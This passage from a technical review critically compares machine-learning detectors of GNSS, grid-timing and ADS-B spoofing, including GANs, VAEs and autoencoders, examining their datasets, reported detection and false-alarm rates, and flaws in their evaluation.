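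The detector is a DenseNet, a type of CNN in which each layer receives the output of all the layers before it. The generator is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Liu and colleagues trained it on Comma2k19, a public driving dataset that combines satellite positions with readings from the car's internal data network and inertial sensors. The dataset covers ordinary driving, so they needed the generator to fabricate abnormal data.

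They conclude that the scheme is suitable for digital-twin vehicles. But the generator was trained only on normal drives, so its output may have little in common with the false positions a spoofer would cause.

Power grids depend on GPS for time. A phasor measurement unit samples the voltage and current at one point in the grid and stamps each measurement with GPS time, so that operators can compare the phase of the alternating current at distant points. A timing error of Δt seconds shifts the apparent phase by 360·f·Δt degrees, where f is the grid frequency in hertz. At 60 hertz, a one-millisecond error shifts the apparent phase by 21.6 degrees, even though the grid is unchanged.

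*Defense Method for Smart Grid GPS Spoofing Attack Based on BiLSTM* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) presents a Wasserstein GAN that protects smart grids from GPS spoofing. A penalty on the critic's gradient keeps its output from changing too fast. The generator and the critic each contain an LSTM that reads each sequence forwards and backwards, and self-attention, which lets the network weigh distant parts of the sequence against one another. One part of the system detects the attack and another repairs the measurements. In simulated attacks on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard grid model with 39 nodes, the method outperformed existing ones on most measures.

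A generative model has an obvious advantage over a classifier in repairing false measurements, because a classifier can flag them but cannot supply better ones. Repair also makes false alarms more harmful, because the system may replace an authentic measurement with an estimate.

### Generated training data for drones

Drones are another common subject. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* that drones are exposed to jamming and spoofing because they rely on satellite navigation for both civilian and military missions. In drone research, GANs have mainly been used to produce extra training data for a different kind of detector.

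*Security Analysis against Spoofing Attacks for Distributed UAVs* (Kim, Nalluri and colleagues, 2020) examined whether GAN output was good enough for this purpose. The researchers ran real flight-control software in a physics simulator. The drone rose 10 metres, circled at a radius of 10 metres and landed, while the program recorded 15 values from the drone's inertial sensors and GPS. The researchers trained a standard GAN, a Softmax GAN and a Wasserstein GAN to generate short segments of such a flight.

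They then checked for mode collapse by comparing the generated segments with one another, and measured how close each came to a real segment. They also plotted the generated positions beside the real flight path. The standard GAN produced samples that were recognisably close to the path "but still not ideal". The other two variants were designed largely to make training more stable and prevent mode collapse, so one might have expected them to do better.

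Kim and colleagues' detector was an ordinary neural network that predicted the drone's next position and raised an alarm if the prediction was off by more than a metre. Its average error on normal flights was 33 centimetres, but it raised false alarms when the drone took off and when it began to land. These transitions take up only a small part of a flight, so a generator could reproduce them poorly and still produce samples that look realistic on average. Training the detector on those samples would not make it more accurate during the transitions.

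Asif, Rahman and colleagues, in *Adversarial Data-Augmented Resilient Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, went on to train a detector with generated data. They used the UAV Attack Dataset, a public collection of flight logs that includes normal flights and flights with GPS spoofing or jamming. The detector is an autoencoder with 21 inputs and a threshold on its reconstruction error. The GAN never judges a flight itself. It enters during training, which goes roughly as follows:

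1. Train the autoencoder on the original data and compute the reconstruction error of each sample.
2. Mark the samples whose error is close to the threshold or above it as weak points.
3. Train a GAN on the original data and use it to generate new samples for these weak points.
4. Retrain the autoencoder on the original and generated samples until it stops improving on a separate validation set.

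The GAN combines a Wasserstein objective with InfoGAN, a variant in which part of the generator's input controls recognisable properties of the output. In a further version, Asif and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on adversarial samples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to mislead the detector. The three versions had these results on GPS spoofing:

| Training data | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
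|---|---|---|
| Original flights | 94.76% | 5.23% |
| With GAN samples | 98.45% | 1.54% |
| With GAN and adversarial samples | 99.57% | 0.42% |

Adding the GAN samples alone removed about 70% of the errors, the clearest improvement attributed to a GAN in this group of studies. However, the experiment did not test adding the same number of samples from a simpler source, such as copies of real samples with a little noise added. The gain may therefore come from having more data near the threshold, regardless of how it was generated.

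The two columns of results are also suspiciously similar. In every row, the false-alarm rate is 0.01 percentage points below the overall error rate (100% minus the accuracy). The detector may have missed attacks at almost exactly the same rate as it raised false alarms, or both columns may count the same errors, in which case the table contains no separate information about missed attacks.

The choice of inputs raises another doubt. The inputs include latitude, longitude, date and time of day, along with the receiver's jamming indicator. Asif and colleagues analysed which inputs influenced the original detector and found that the time stamp was among the most important for malicious samples. Time has no direct connection with spoofing, but it does distinguish one flight from another, so the detector could have learned when the attacked flights took place.

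The original autoencoder had not learned much about normal flight either. Its reconstructions accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the data, and the final version's accounted for 33%. A detector can still be highly accurate if a few inputs differ strongly between normal and attacked flights, but its accuracy would then depend on those inputs differing in the same way elsewhere.

Adversarial samples do not always help. When Kim and colleagues trained their position predictor on them, its average error on normal flights rose from 33 to 93 centimetres, and its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 64.6%.

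### A GAN compared with an autoencoder

Few researchers have tested a GAN and an autoencoder on the same GNSS data. *A Comparative Assessment of Unsupervised Deep Learning Models for Detecting GPS Spoofing* (Talaei Khoei, Al Shamaileh and colleagues, 2024) compared both with two older kinds of generative network, a convolutional restricted Boltzmann machine and a deep belief network. Half of the 14,000 samples were authentic and half were spoofed, with simulated attacks at three levels of sophistication. Each sample consisted of 11 values from a receiver, including the Doppler shift, the pseudorange, the carrier-to-noise ratio and the outputs of the early and late correlators.

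The researchers removed the labels before training, and the models sorted the samples into clusters without knowing which were spoofed. To judge the clusters, Talaei Khoei and colleagues compared them with the labels afterwards. Their main measures for this were homogeneity h, completeness c and the V-measure, which combines the two:

h = 1 − H(class | cluster) / H(class)

c = 1 − H(cluster | class) / H(cluster)

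V = 2hc / (h + c)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains only spoofed or only authentic samples, and 0 if knowing the cluster gives no information about the class. Completeness is 1 if all samples of each class are in the same cluster. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

| Model | Clusters | Homogeneity | Completeness | Published V-measure | V-measure from the formula |
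|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | 6 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.112 |
| GAN | 6 | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.081 | 0.098 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 6 | 0.110 | 0.076 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Deep belief network | 4 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.060 | 0.075 |

The published V-measures do not match the formula. A V-measure is a harmonic mean, so it must lie between the two numbers it combines, but the values for the autoencoder and the GAN are lower than both. Recalculating the V-measures does not change the ranking of the models.

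It would be wrong to put the GAN's 0.08 next to GANSAT's 99.5% and conclude that one GAN works and the other does not. The V-measure is not a share of correct answers, and it depends heavily on the number of clusters. These examples assume a dataset that is half spoofed, in which someone labels each cluster according to its majority:

| Clusters | Accuracy | V-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal clusters, each 99% pure | 99% | 0.92 |
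| Six equal clusters, each completely pure | 100% | 0.56 |
| Two equal clusters, each two-thirds pure | 67% | 0.08 |

The six pure clusters separate spoofed from authentic samples perfectly but score much lower than the two slightly impure clusters because they split each class into three parts.

Homogeneity puts upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of the same labelling. With a homogeneity of 0.112, the GAN's clusters would classify between 56% and 69% of the samples correctly, compared with 57% to 71% for the autoencoder's and 50% for guessing. So both models found groups that had little to do with spoofing, and the ranges overlap so much that the autoencoder's higher homogeneity may not mean better detection.

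The autoencoder's clusters were distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.96, on a scale where 1 means that samples are close to their own cluster and far from the next. One possible explanation is that the model, which had no labels, grouped signals by satellite rather than by whether they were spoofed. The 11 values include the satellite's number and the time of the week, and the differences between satellites may well be larger than those between spoofed and authentic signals.

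### GANs in recent GNSS research

GAN detectors for GNSS spoofing seem to have become rare since 2024. Research on related problems still uses GANs to generate training data. Nie and Yang (2025), in *Attention-GANs*, generate additional GNSS data to train a classifier that recognises when buildings block the direct path from a satellite. *Few shot recognition and classification framework* uses a conditional GAN to generate more examples of each type of jamming for training a CNN. This improved accuracy by 8% over a semi-supervised GAN when few real examples were available. Both tasks involve known classes with some real examples of each, unlike the detection of unknown spoofing attacks.

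Recent spoofing detectors often use Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Transformers use attention to relate different parts of a sequence, and they need no generator or discriminator. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* reports a 0.16% error rate for a Transformer-type model that was trained on simulated attacks and can run while the receiver is operating.

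Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on quantities that a receiver measures while tracking satellites, such as the carrier-to-noise ratio and indicators of a distorted correlation peak, which they first weighted and merged into fewer features. The detector was 100% accurate on three public datasets, TEXBAT, OAKBAT and FGI-SpoofRepo, and it outperformed conventional statistical tests and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

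Neither Transformer study needed GAN-generated counterfeits for training. Other researchers still train models to learn what authentic signals look like, but they use variational autoencoders, sometimes combined with a GAN.

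## Detectors that combine GANs, autoencoders and other models

Most detectors that learn only from authentic satellite signals are autoencoders or VAEs, not GANs. Some researchers have added a GAN's critic, an LSTM or a simulated quantum circuit, but it is often hard to tell how much the addition helps.

### Training on authentic signals alone

Such a detector encodes and reconstructs a set of measured features, such as the received power and the shape of the correlation peak. It flags the sample if the anomaly score, usually the reconstruction error, exceeds a threshold. The threshold also comes from authentic data. If a designer accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% and has 12,500 training samples, the threshold is the score that 125 of them exceed. This guarantees a rate of 1% only on the training samples, and the rate on new authentic signals can be much higher.

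### A VAE for power-grid clocks

In *Representation Learning based Time Synchronization Attack Detection for Synchrophasors* (2023), Iqbal, Aman and Sikdar used a VAE to protect the GPS clocks of phasor measurement units. They note that a timing error above 26.5 microseconds, or about 0.6 degrees of phase error at 60 hertz, could lead to blackouts.

The detector examines six features 50 times a second. Two are the received power and the carrier-to-noise ratio, and the other four describe the shape of the correlation peak. One of these is the ratio metric:

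m = (E + L) / P

E and L are the outputs of correlators half a chip early and half a chip late, and P is the output at the centre. For a clean triangular peak, E and L are each 0.5 and P is 1, so m is 1. If an equally strong counterfeit arrives 0.2 chips late and in phase, the receiver settles midway between the two peaks, where E and L are each 1.0 and P is 1.8, so m rises to 1.11. A detector benefits from several metrics because one that only compares E and L would miss this counterfeit, since they are still equal.

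The encoder compresses the six features into a code of two numbers. Iqbal and colleagues use the code's distance from zero as their score, rather than the reconstruction error, because the penalty in a VAE's training objective pulls the codes of authentic samples towards zero. Nothing in the training pushes the codes of spoofed samples away from zero, so the method relies on the encoder mapping unfamiliar inputs elsewhere. It mostly did, although the codes of some DS-7 samples were very close to zero.

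The VAE trained only on TEXBAT's clean stationary recording. The researchers then tested it on three attacks that shift the receiver's time. The counterfeit signals are ten times as powerful as the authentic ones in DS-2, slightly more powerful in DS-3 and about equal in DS-7. Each cell gives the detection probability followed by the measured false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm setting | DS-2 | DS-3 | DS-7 |
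|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% / 23.60% | 100% / 10.92% | 99.63% / 10.29% |
| 1% | 99.99% / 13.19% | 100% / 3.77% | 98.39% / 2.47% |
| 0.1% | 99.96% / 1.51% | 100% / 0.89% | 91.46% / 0.82% |

The main result, 98% detection with a 2.5% false-alarm rate on DS-7, comes from the 1% setting. Iqbal and colleagues also trained three supervised classifiers on labelled examples of authentic and spoofed signals. When they left DS-7 out of the training data, the best classifier detected only 36% of the spoofed samples in DS-7.

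The VAE's detection probability on DS-7 was measured on more than five minutes of spoofed signal, but its false-alarm rate was measured on very little authentic signal. The published accuracy figures imply that only about 4% of the DS-7 samples were authentic, or some 730 samples from 15 seconds of recording. A false-alarm rate of 2.47% is therefore about 18 samples. The authentic samples were also not independent of the training data, because DS-7 starts from the same clean recording that the VAE was trained on. Even under these favourable conditions, the VAE flagged 13% of the authentic minute in DS-2 with the false-alarm setting at 1%.

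A more demanding test would include many kinds of authentic reception. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2017), by Wesson, Gross and colleagues, evaluated a statistical detector on 27 recordings, of which six contained spoofing and 14 contained strong multipath (reflected signals). A detector that misclassifies reflections as spoofing could do well on the stationary TEXBAT recordings but would fail such a test.

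### Judging two seconds at a time

The first VAE evaluates each sample separately. *A Time-Series Based Convolutional VAE for Spoof Detection in Commercial GPS Receivers* (Iqbal, Aman and Sikdar, 2025) uses windows of 100 consecutive samples, or two seconds, so that the network can also learn how the features normally change. The convolutional layers detect local patterns in each window, and the encoder compresses the window's 700 values into 20. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error at each point in time.

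The researchers trained this version on both of TEXBAT's clean recordings, one from a stationary antenna and one from a moving antenna, and held out six attack scenarios. At a setting of 0.1%, the detector caught at least 99.96% of the spoofed samples in each scenario from DS-2 to DS-6, with measured false-alarm rates of up to 5.15%. On DS-7, it caught 85.92% at a false-alarm rate of 0.77%. Changing the setting to 1% raised the DS-7 detection rate to 89.20% and the false-alarm rate to 3.08%.

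Most of the misses on DS-7 occur in one stretch of roughly half a minute. About 40 seconds into the attack, the spoofer starts to pull the correlation peak away from its true position. The authentic and counterfeit signals then partly cancel each other, and the features return to values typical of clean reception. Accuracy returns to nearly 100% after this stretch.

A gap of half a minute might not matter much to a power grid. *Quantum-Classical Hybrid Framework for Zero-Day Time-Push GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Enan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that the spoofer in DS-2 and DS-3 shifts the signal by 1.2 metres a second. At that speed it would need nearly two hours to cause an error of 26.5 microseconds. If DS-7 is similarly slow, a detector that recognises the attack a minute late still leaves plenty of time to respond, though a faster attack would leave less.

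One of the detector's seven features requires extra hardware. It compares the two sides of the correlation peak using nine closely spaced correlators, all within about a tenth of a chip of the centre. Eight of them are additional to those in an ordinary receiver. Iqbal and colleagues retrained the network without this feature and found little change on the other attacks, but a large drop on DS-7:

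| False-alarm setting | DS-7 detection with the feature | DS-7 detection without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.20% | 67.66% |
| 0.1% | 85.92% | 61.82% |
| 0.001% | 78.10% | 54.08% |

The extra correlators therefore add 22 to 24 percentage points. The two-second window, the design's main innovation, has no similar test, so its contribution is unknown.

Comparing the two VAEs raises doubts about whether the window helps. Without the extra correlators, the time-series version uses the same six features as the 2023 detector, yet it detected 68% of the spoofed samples in DS-7, compared with 98% for the earlier detector, at nearly the same measured false-alarm rate. The newer model may have learned to accept small distortions as normal because its training data includes recordings from a moving antenna in a city, where reflections distort the correlation peak. The two detectors also use different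 anomaly scores, which could explain the gap too, and no experiment separates these explanations.

Iqbal and colleagues also tested the detector on a simulated drive through the Woodlands area of Singapore. With all seven features and a setting of 1%, it flagged less than 2% of the authentic samples on two clean routes and 99.97% of the spoofed samples in a simulated attack. They present this as evidence that the detector transfers to other places, but the test mainly shows that it accepts very clean signals, because a simulated signal contains no real reflections from Singapore's buildings and passes through no real antenna.

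In the reverse experiment, a model trained on the two simulated routes wrongly flagged between 94% and 100% of the authentic samples in TEXBAT's moving-antenna recordings as spoofed at the 1% setting. Its training data contained no ordinary interference or reflections, and it classified them as spoofing.

### Adding a critic to the reconstruction

Iqbal, Aman and Sikdar also published a VAE-GAN in 2024. It is the only detector in this section that contains a GAN. *Agentic Satellite-Augmented Low-Altitude Economy and Terrestrial Networks* describes how it combines the two models. In outline, a VAE-GAN works as follows:

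1. The encoder compresses a sample of authentic features, and the decoder reconstructs it.
2. A critic compares authentic samples with reconstructions and learns to score the authentic ones higher.
3. The decoder learns both to reduce the reconstruction error and to raise the critic's score.
4. In use, the detector considers both the reconstruction error and the critic's output.

The critic is meant to correct the blurriness of VAE reconstructions. Suppose an authentic feature is always either −1 or +1, and the code does not record which. The decoder can minimise its average squared error by always producing 0, a value that never occurs in authentic data. It would then perfectly reconstruct a spoofed sample with a value of 0. A critic that has learned the authentic values should give 0 a low score.

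The VAE in turn is meant to stabilise the GAN. Its decoder has to reconstruct every training sample, so it cannot easily collapse into producing a single kind of output. *Agentic Satellite-Augmented Low-Altitude Economy and Terrestrial Networks* says the combination makes training more stable, but also lists training instability and sensitivity to settings among the method's weaknesses. Like other GAN discriminators, the critic is also limited by training against imperfect copies of authentic signals rather than an attacker's counterfeits.

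The same survey reports that the VAE-GAN improved the detection probability on DS-7 by "over 50%" compared with a supervised method. It doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points, and it doesn't give the supervised method's result. Enan and colleagues put the VAE-GAN's lowest miss rate on DS-7 at 5.31%, which corresponds to a detection probability of about 95%. The supervised method's detection probability would then be about 45% if the gain was 50 percentage points, or about 63% if it was a relative gain of 50%.

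The "over 50%" gain seems more likely to be in percentage points. The best supervised classifier in the 2023 VAE study detected 36% of DS-7, and the best of five tested by Enan and colleagues detected 46%. Compared with 36%, the VAE-GAN's relative gain would be about 160%, which would probably not be described as "over 50%". But the survey also reports a 41.8% improvement over a supervised neural network for a plain VAE, which detected 92.5%. That network therefore detected 51% if the improvement is in percentage points, or 65% if it is relative. If the VAE-GAN was compared with a similarly strong network, its gain could still be relative.

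Either way, the figure does not show what the critic contributed, because the supervised method differs from the VAE-GAN in its training data as well as its design. A better comparison is with the same group's plain VAE. Enan and colleagues report miss rates of 7.5% for that VAE and 5.31% for the VAE-GAN at their more lenient thresholds. At strict thresholds the plain VAE does better, with a miss rate of 13.25% against 23.26% for the VAE-GAN. But the plain VAE also received the outputs of five extra pairs of correlators, so this comparison does not isolate the critic's effect either.

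Iqbal and colleagues compared the VAE-GAN with their time-series VAE on DS-7. Each cell again gives the detection probability and the measured false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm setting | VAE-GAN | Time-series VAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.36% / 0.00% | 93.14% / 7.32% |
| 1% | 90.65% / 0.00% | 90.20% / 3.08% |
| 0.1% | 76.74% / 0.00% | 85.92% / 0.77% |

(The time-series VAE's 90.20% appears as 89.20% in the study's main results.) The researchers conclude that the two models are similar at the looser settings and that the time-series VAE is better at 0.1%. But they compared the two at the same setting, not at the same measured false-alarm rate. The VAE-GAN detected 93.36% with no false alarms. The time-series VAE had no false alarms only at its strictest setting, 0.001%, where it detected 78.10%.

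On this reading, the VAE-GAN is clearly the better detector for DS-7. But its false alarm rate of 0.00% again comes from roughly 15 seconds of authentic signal, recorded at the same site and with the same equipment as the training data. The results therefore don't show whether it would also raise fewer false alarms at other sites or with other equipment.

### A simulated quantum layer

Enan and colleagues built a hybrid quantum-classical autoencoder, not a GAN, to detect attacks that shift the time of stationary receivers. Its 52 inputs are the carrier-to-noise ratio, Doppler shift, carrier phase and pseudorange from each of 13 satellite channels.

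An ordinary encoder reduces the 52 inputs to 16 numbers, which set the 16 components of the state of four qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The circuit rotates and links the qubits in three layers. Measuring them yields four numbers, from which an ordinary decoder reconstructs the inputs. The circuit has 12 adjustable angles, while the rest of the network has more than 8,000 parameters. Enan and colleagues simulated the circuit on a conventional computer, without the noise of real quantum hardware.

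The threshold is Q3 + 1.5·(Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the reconstruction errors on a validation set. The validation set is a fifth of the clean stationary recording. All three attacks, DS-2, DS-3 and DS-7, were absent from training and from the choice of threshold. Averaged over ten runs, the hybrid and a conventional autoencoder had these results:

| Measure | Conventional autoencoder | Hybrid |
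|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, DS-7 | 98.27% | 98.15% |
| False-alarm rate, DS-7 | 4.32% | 1.44% |
| False-alarm rate, DS-3 | 23.47% | 10.15% |
| False-alarm rate, DS-2 | 30.48% | 14.32% |

Both models detected every spoofed sample in DS-2 and DS-3, so the hybrid's only advantage was that it reduced false alarms by more than half.

The hybrid's smaller size, rather than its quantum circuit, may explain the result. The hybrid has fewer layers than the conventional autoencoder and a third fewer parameters, and it compresses the data to four numbers instead of 16, so it may be less likely to memorise the training recording. Enan and colleagues partly addressed this objection by trying several sizes of conventional autoencoder and reporting the best. A more direct test would keep the hybrid's design but replace the circuit with an ordinary layer that turns 16 numbers into four.

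They also conclude that the hybrid outperforms the VAE approach on DS-7, but they compare it only with the VAE that detected 92.5%. The 2023 VAE detected 98.39%, slightly more than the hybrid, with a somewhat higher false-alarm rate of 2.47%. The detectors use different features, so neither comparison shows which type of network is better.

The choice of features is probably a greater problem for practical use. Pseudorange and Doppler shift depend on where the satellites are, and a pseudorange can change by hundreds of metres a second even when the receiver is stationary. A model trained on one recording of a few minutes learns the values for that time and place. The attack recordings share the same satellite positions because they start from the same clean signals. An hour later the authentic values would be very different, and the detector would probably flag them all as spoofed. The features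 that Iqbal and colleagues use in their VAEs depend much less on satellite positions.

### Recurrent networks

Some designs add a network with a memory, such as an LSTM. The LSTM-CVAE, which is not a GAN either, combines an LSTM with a form of VAE. Researchers have applied it to five quantities from TEXBAT: power, carrier-to-noise ratio, pseudorange, Doppler shift and carrier phase. Because its inputs include pseudorange and Doppler shift, it also needs testing on authentic recordings made at other times.

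A design from the European Space Agency (ESA) uses a recurrent autoencoder only as a first stage. The autoencoder learns, without labels, to compress a series of outputs from many correlators. A second network then classifies each moment as under attack or not. This network trains on labelled data, so the design again depends on recorded or simulated attacks.

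## Generative detectors for ADS-B messages

A GNSS receiver can check for spoofing using all the measurements it makes while processing satellite signals. Air traffic control has less information because it usually works with decoded ADS-B messages. Most ADS-B detectors therefore judge whether a series of reported positions, speeds and headings looks like a real flight. Only a few are GANs, and there is less evidence for them than for autoencoders and ordinary classifiers.

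### Tracks or radio signals

A single false ADS-B message is usually hard to detect because almost any position, speed or altitude is normal for some flight. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (Ngamboé, Marrocco et al., 2025) gives the example of an aircraft at 10,000 feet, which is ordinary on a domestic flight but strange over the Atlantic, where airliners cruise above 30,000 feet. A series of messages is easier to check because the values should be consistent with one another. An airliner that reports 450 knots should move about 2.3 kilometres in ten seconds, roughly along its reported heading, and its altitude should change at the reported vertical rate.

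The usual input is a window of consecutive messages, which has to be long enough to show slow changes. Aircraft transmit so often that 30 messages cover only about 13 seconds. Chevrot, Vernotte and Legeard (2021), in *DAE*, kept one message every two seconds, so that 30 messages covered a minute.

Tracks are also much easier to obtain than waveforms. OpenSky and commercial flight trackers supply decoded messages from thousands of receivers, whereas Ying and colleagues had to build a receiver and record the radio signals themselves. However, a waveform can reveal spoofing even when the messages describe a normal flight.

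### GANs trained on flight tracks

In 2019, Li, Wang and colleagues published a GAN detector for ADS-B whose generator and discriminator are both LSTMs. They are not the group that applied a GAN to GNSS acquisition. Chevrot and colleagues describe the design as LSTM autoencoders inside a GAN, so it doesn't need a search like AnoGAN's.

The anomaly score combines the autoencoder's reconstruction error with the discriminator's loss, so the discriminator may help detect a false track that the autoencoder reconstructs with little error. Setting the threshold requires normal data but no examples of attacks.

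The researchers tested the detector on real ADS-B data and concluded that it was accurate and robust. Chevrot and colleagues object that the study can't show that the method works because it lacks measures such as precision and recall (also called detection probability). Li, Wang and Tian, who helped develop this GAN, also worked on VAE-SVDD, a 2021 detector that has no discriminator.

In *Anomaly Detection using GANs in OpenSky Network*, Gökgöz proposes a similar combination of a GAN and LSTMs, but for flight safety rather than security, to spot unusual behaviour that might precede an accident. The model uses OpenSky's state vectors, which summarise an aircraft's latest position, velocity and identity. Gökgöz adds weekly, monthly and yearly patterns so the model can also learn about seasonal flights.

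Gökgöz changes the training objective so that the GAN also learns an encoder E, the inverse of the generator G. The anomaly score of a sample x is its reconstruction loss, the difference between x and G(E(x)).

Gökgöz left the evaluation to future work, so the design has no attack data or detection rates. One promising feature for detecting GNSS spoofing is that OpenSky's state vectors contain altitude from both air pressure and satellite navigation, so a model could learn the normal gap between them, which spoofing often disturbs.

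A more recent design uses a GAN only to prepare training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ADS-B abnormal data detection model based on WGAN-XGBoost*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on ADS-B data to generate abnormal samples. They then trained XGBoost, a classifier made up of many decision trees, on the original and generated data together. The classifier's accuracy and precision both exceeded 99.9%, and it processed 243,792 data points in about two seconds. The researchers also checked it against real abnormal events.

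XGBoost beat three simple classifiers: naive Bayes, logistic regression and a perceptron. This comparison shows that XGBoost was a good choice, but not that the GAN helped. Showing that would require training XGBoost with and without the generated samples and testing both versions on the same real anomalies.

### An autoencoder for each route

*Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (Habler and Shabtai, 2017) describes its detector as the first use of machine learning to secure ADS-B. An LSTM compresses a window of 15 messages into a fixed number of values, and a second LSTM reconstructs the messages from them, without a discriminator. Flights between two airports tend to follow similar paths, so Habler and Shabtai trained a separate model for each route. Each model's inputs include the aircraft's distances from fixed points near both ends of the average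 path.

For a window of messages xᵢ with reconstructions x̂ᵢ, the anomaly score is

A = Σᵢ (1 − cos(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ))

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of values are proportional and smaller otherwise. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows from normal flights exceed.

Habler and Shabtai altered 70 consecutive messages in each test flight. They multiplied the values by random numbers between 0 and 2, pasted in a segment from a flight between Thailand and Uzbekistan, or made the altitude drift by 400 feet more with each message. The ranges below cover the six routes:

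| Alteration | Altered windows detected | Messages until first detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 98.4–98.8% | 1 |
| Segment from another route | 97.1–98.8% | 1 |
| Altitude drifting upwards | 36.9–59.0% | 27–37 |
| Altitude drifting downwards | 45.1–65.5% | 26–35 |

The study's main result is that the detector eventually flagged every attack. But by the time it first flagged an altitude drift, the reported altitude was wrong by between 10,600 and 15,000 feet on average, depending on the route. Controllers usually keep airliners only 1,000 feet apart vertically. The drift is harder to detect because it affects just one of the many values in each message.

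Between 4% and 6% of normal windows also set off an alarm. Requiring 15 suspicious windows in a row reduced this to between 0.05% and 1.28%. The detector still caught every attack, though it would have needed more time.

### A VAE and an autoencoder with three decoders

VAE-SVDD, the 2021 detector from the group behind the 2019 GAN, combines a VAE with support vector data description (SVDD). The VAE reconstructs the messages, and SVDD fits a boundary around the reconstruction errors of normal data. The detector flags messages whose errors fall outside it, so no one has to choose a threshold by hand.

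Chevrot and colleagues tested this model and the LSTM autoencoder against their own design, an autoencoder with one encoder and three decoders. Each decoder learns only one phase of flight: climb, cruise or descent. All three models trained on flights within Europe. The test attacks were alterations of later flights on the same routes, and a further test used authentic flights from Europe, America and Australia. Each cell gives the detection probability followed by the false-alarm rate:

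| Test | LSTM autoencoder | VAE-SVDD | Three decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift in speed | 80.9% / 0.1% | 93.0% / 4.3% | 91.2% / 1.2% |
| Invented crash | 0.3% / 0.1% | 42.6% / 3.7% | 92.9% / 0.4% |
| Constant shift of about 132 km | 3.3% / 0.1% | 7.7% / 4.6% | 5.3% / 0.4% |
| Authentic flights worldwide | – / 0.6% | – / 10.1% | – / 1.1% |

In the data, the invented crash resembles an ordinary descent, which a single decoder has learned to reconstruct. Separate decoders help because Chevrot and colleagues programmed their model to treat any aircraft more than 300 kilometres from its departure and arrival airports as cruising. A mid-route crash therefore goes to the cruise decoder, which reconstructs it badly.

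All three models nearly always missed the constant shift. The researchers had replaced latitude and longitude in the inputs with the distance between consecutive positions so that their model would work anywhere. A track shifted by 132 kilometres has the same distances between positions as the real one, except when the shift begins and ends. Habler and Shabtai's route-specific models use coordinates and might well detect such a shift, but each works only on its own route.

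### Recognising the transmitter

Ying and colleagues' detector, SODA, is a pair of classifiers rather than a generative model. The first uses a message's raw waveform to classify whether the message came from the researchers' spoofing equipment. Its detection probability is high for the kinds of attack in its training data, but when trained on replayed message contents and invented aircraft, it detected only 13.59% of attacks that replayed a recorded waveform.

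The second classifier is meant to detect a real aircraft transmitting under another aircraft's address. It predicts which aircraft sent a message and compares the prediction with the address in the message. Its input is the phase of the radio wave at 240 points. Ying and colleagues left out the amplitude because it encodes the address, which a network could simply learn to read.

With 238 aircraft and 1,000 messages from each, the classifier identified the sender correctly 96.66% of the time. The phase also depends on the Doppler shift, and the messages came from only two days, so the network may partly have recognised individual flights rather than transmitters. It can also choose only among those 238 aircraft, so an airliner visiting for the first time would look like an impostor unless the system could recognise new aircraft.

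### Pre-training and labelled attacks

Ngamboé and colleagues compared two newer kinds of network, a Transformer and an extended LSTM (xLSTM), which has a larger memory than an ordinary LSTM. Neither is a GAN. Training had three steps:

1. The network learned to predict the next message in genuine tracks, without any labels.
2. The researchers made four copies and trained each on labelled data to recognise one class: false altitude, false ground speed, false heading or genuine.
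3. They combined the four copies into one detector, which chooses the class with the highest probability.

The attacks increased the error gradually, by 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of speed or one degree of heading per message. The networks process 50 messages at a time, which span about eight minutes because the OpenSky data contain one message every ten seconds. If an attack lasts for a whole window, the last message is wrong by 4,100 feet, 95 knots or 50 degrees. Each attack altered only one value, so a false altitude could rise while the reported vertical rate remained zero.

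The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The xLSTM reached 98.9% and the Transformer 94.3%. The xLSTM took 7.26 seconds to classify a message, and the Transformer took 2.1 seconds. Ngamboé and colleagues consider the longer delay acceptable in quiet airspace because rotating radars take 5 to 12 seconds to update. They do not report how long an attack has to last before the detector flags it.

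The study also tested an autoencoder trained only on genuine tracks, which had an F1 score of 89.1%. The autoencoder's reported false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the lowest of all the models, must be an error. Half of the test data were attacks, so its published precision and recall imply a rate of about 11%. The lowest rate is therefore probably the xLSTM's 1.8%.

Ngamboé and colleagues also conclude that their method outperforms earlier detectors, based on an F1 score of 98.9% for false ground speed, compared with 93.9% for Chevrot and colleagues' autoencoder on a similar attack. However, the two scores come from different flights and rates of drift. More importantly, the xLSTM was trained on labelled examples of the same attack, while the autoencoder was trained without any.

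One test froze the aircraft's position and dropped its ground speed to zero, an attack that was absent from training. The xLSTM's F1 score fell to 91.0% and the Transformer's to 83.2%. This is some evidence that the xLSTM can recognise new attacks, but the test is not demanding, because a simple limit on how fast the speed can change would catch this attack.

### Honest flights that look like attacks

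A flight can get a high anomaly score for many reasons other than spoofing. Pilots fly around thunderstorms, circle while they wait to land, abandon approaches and divert to other airports. If such manoeuvres are rare in the training data, the detector will reconstruct them poorly.

Chevrot and colleagues included a real example, Ryanair flight 4978 from Athens to Vilnius on 23 May 2021. The authorities in Belarus forced the aircraft to divert to Minsk while it was over the country. It broadcast its true position throughout. Chevrot and colleagues counted every message from the emergency declaration until landing as an anomaly for the models to detect.

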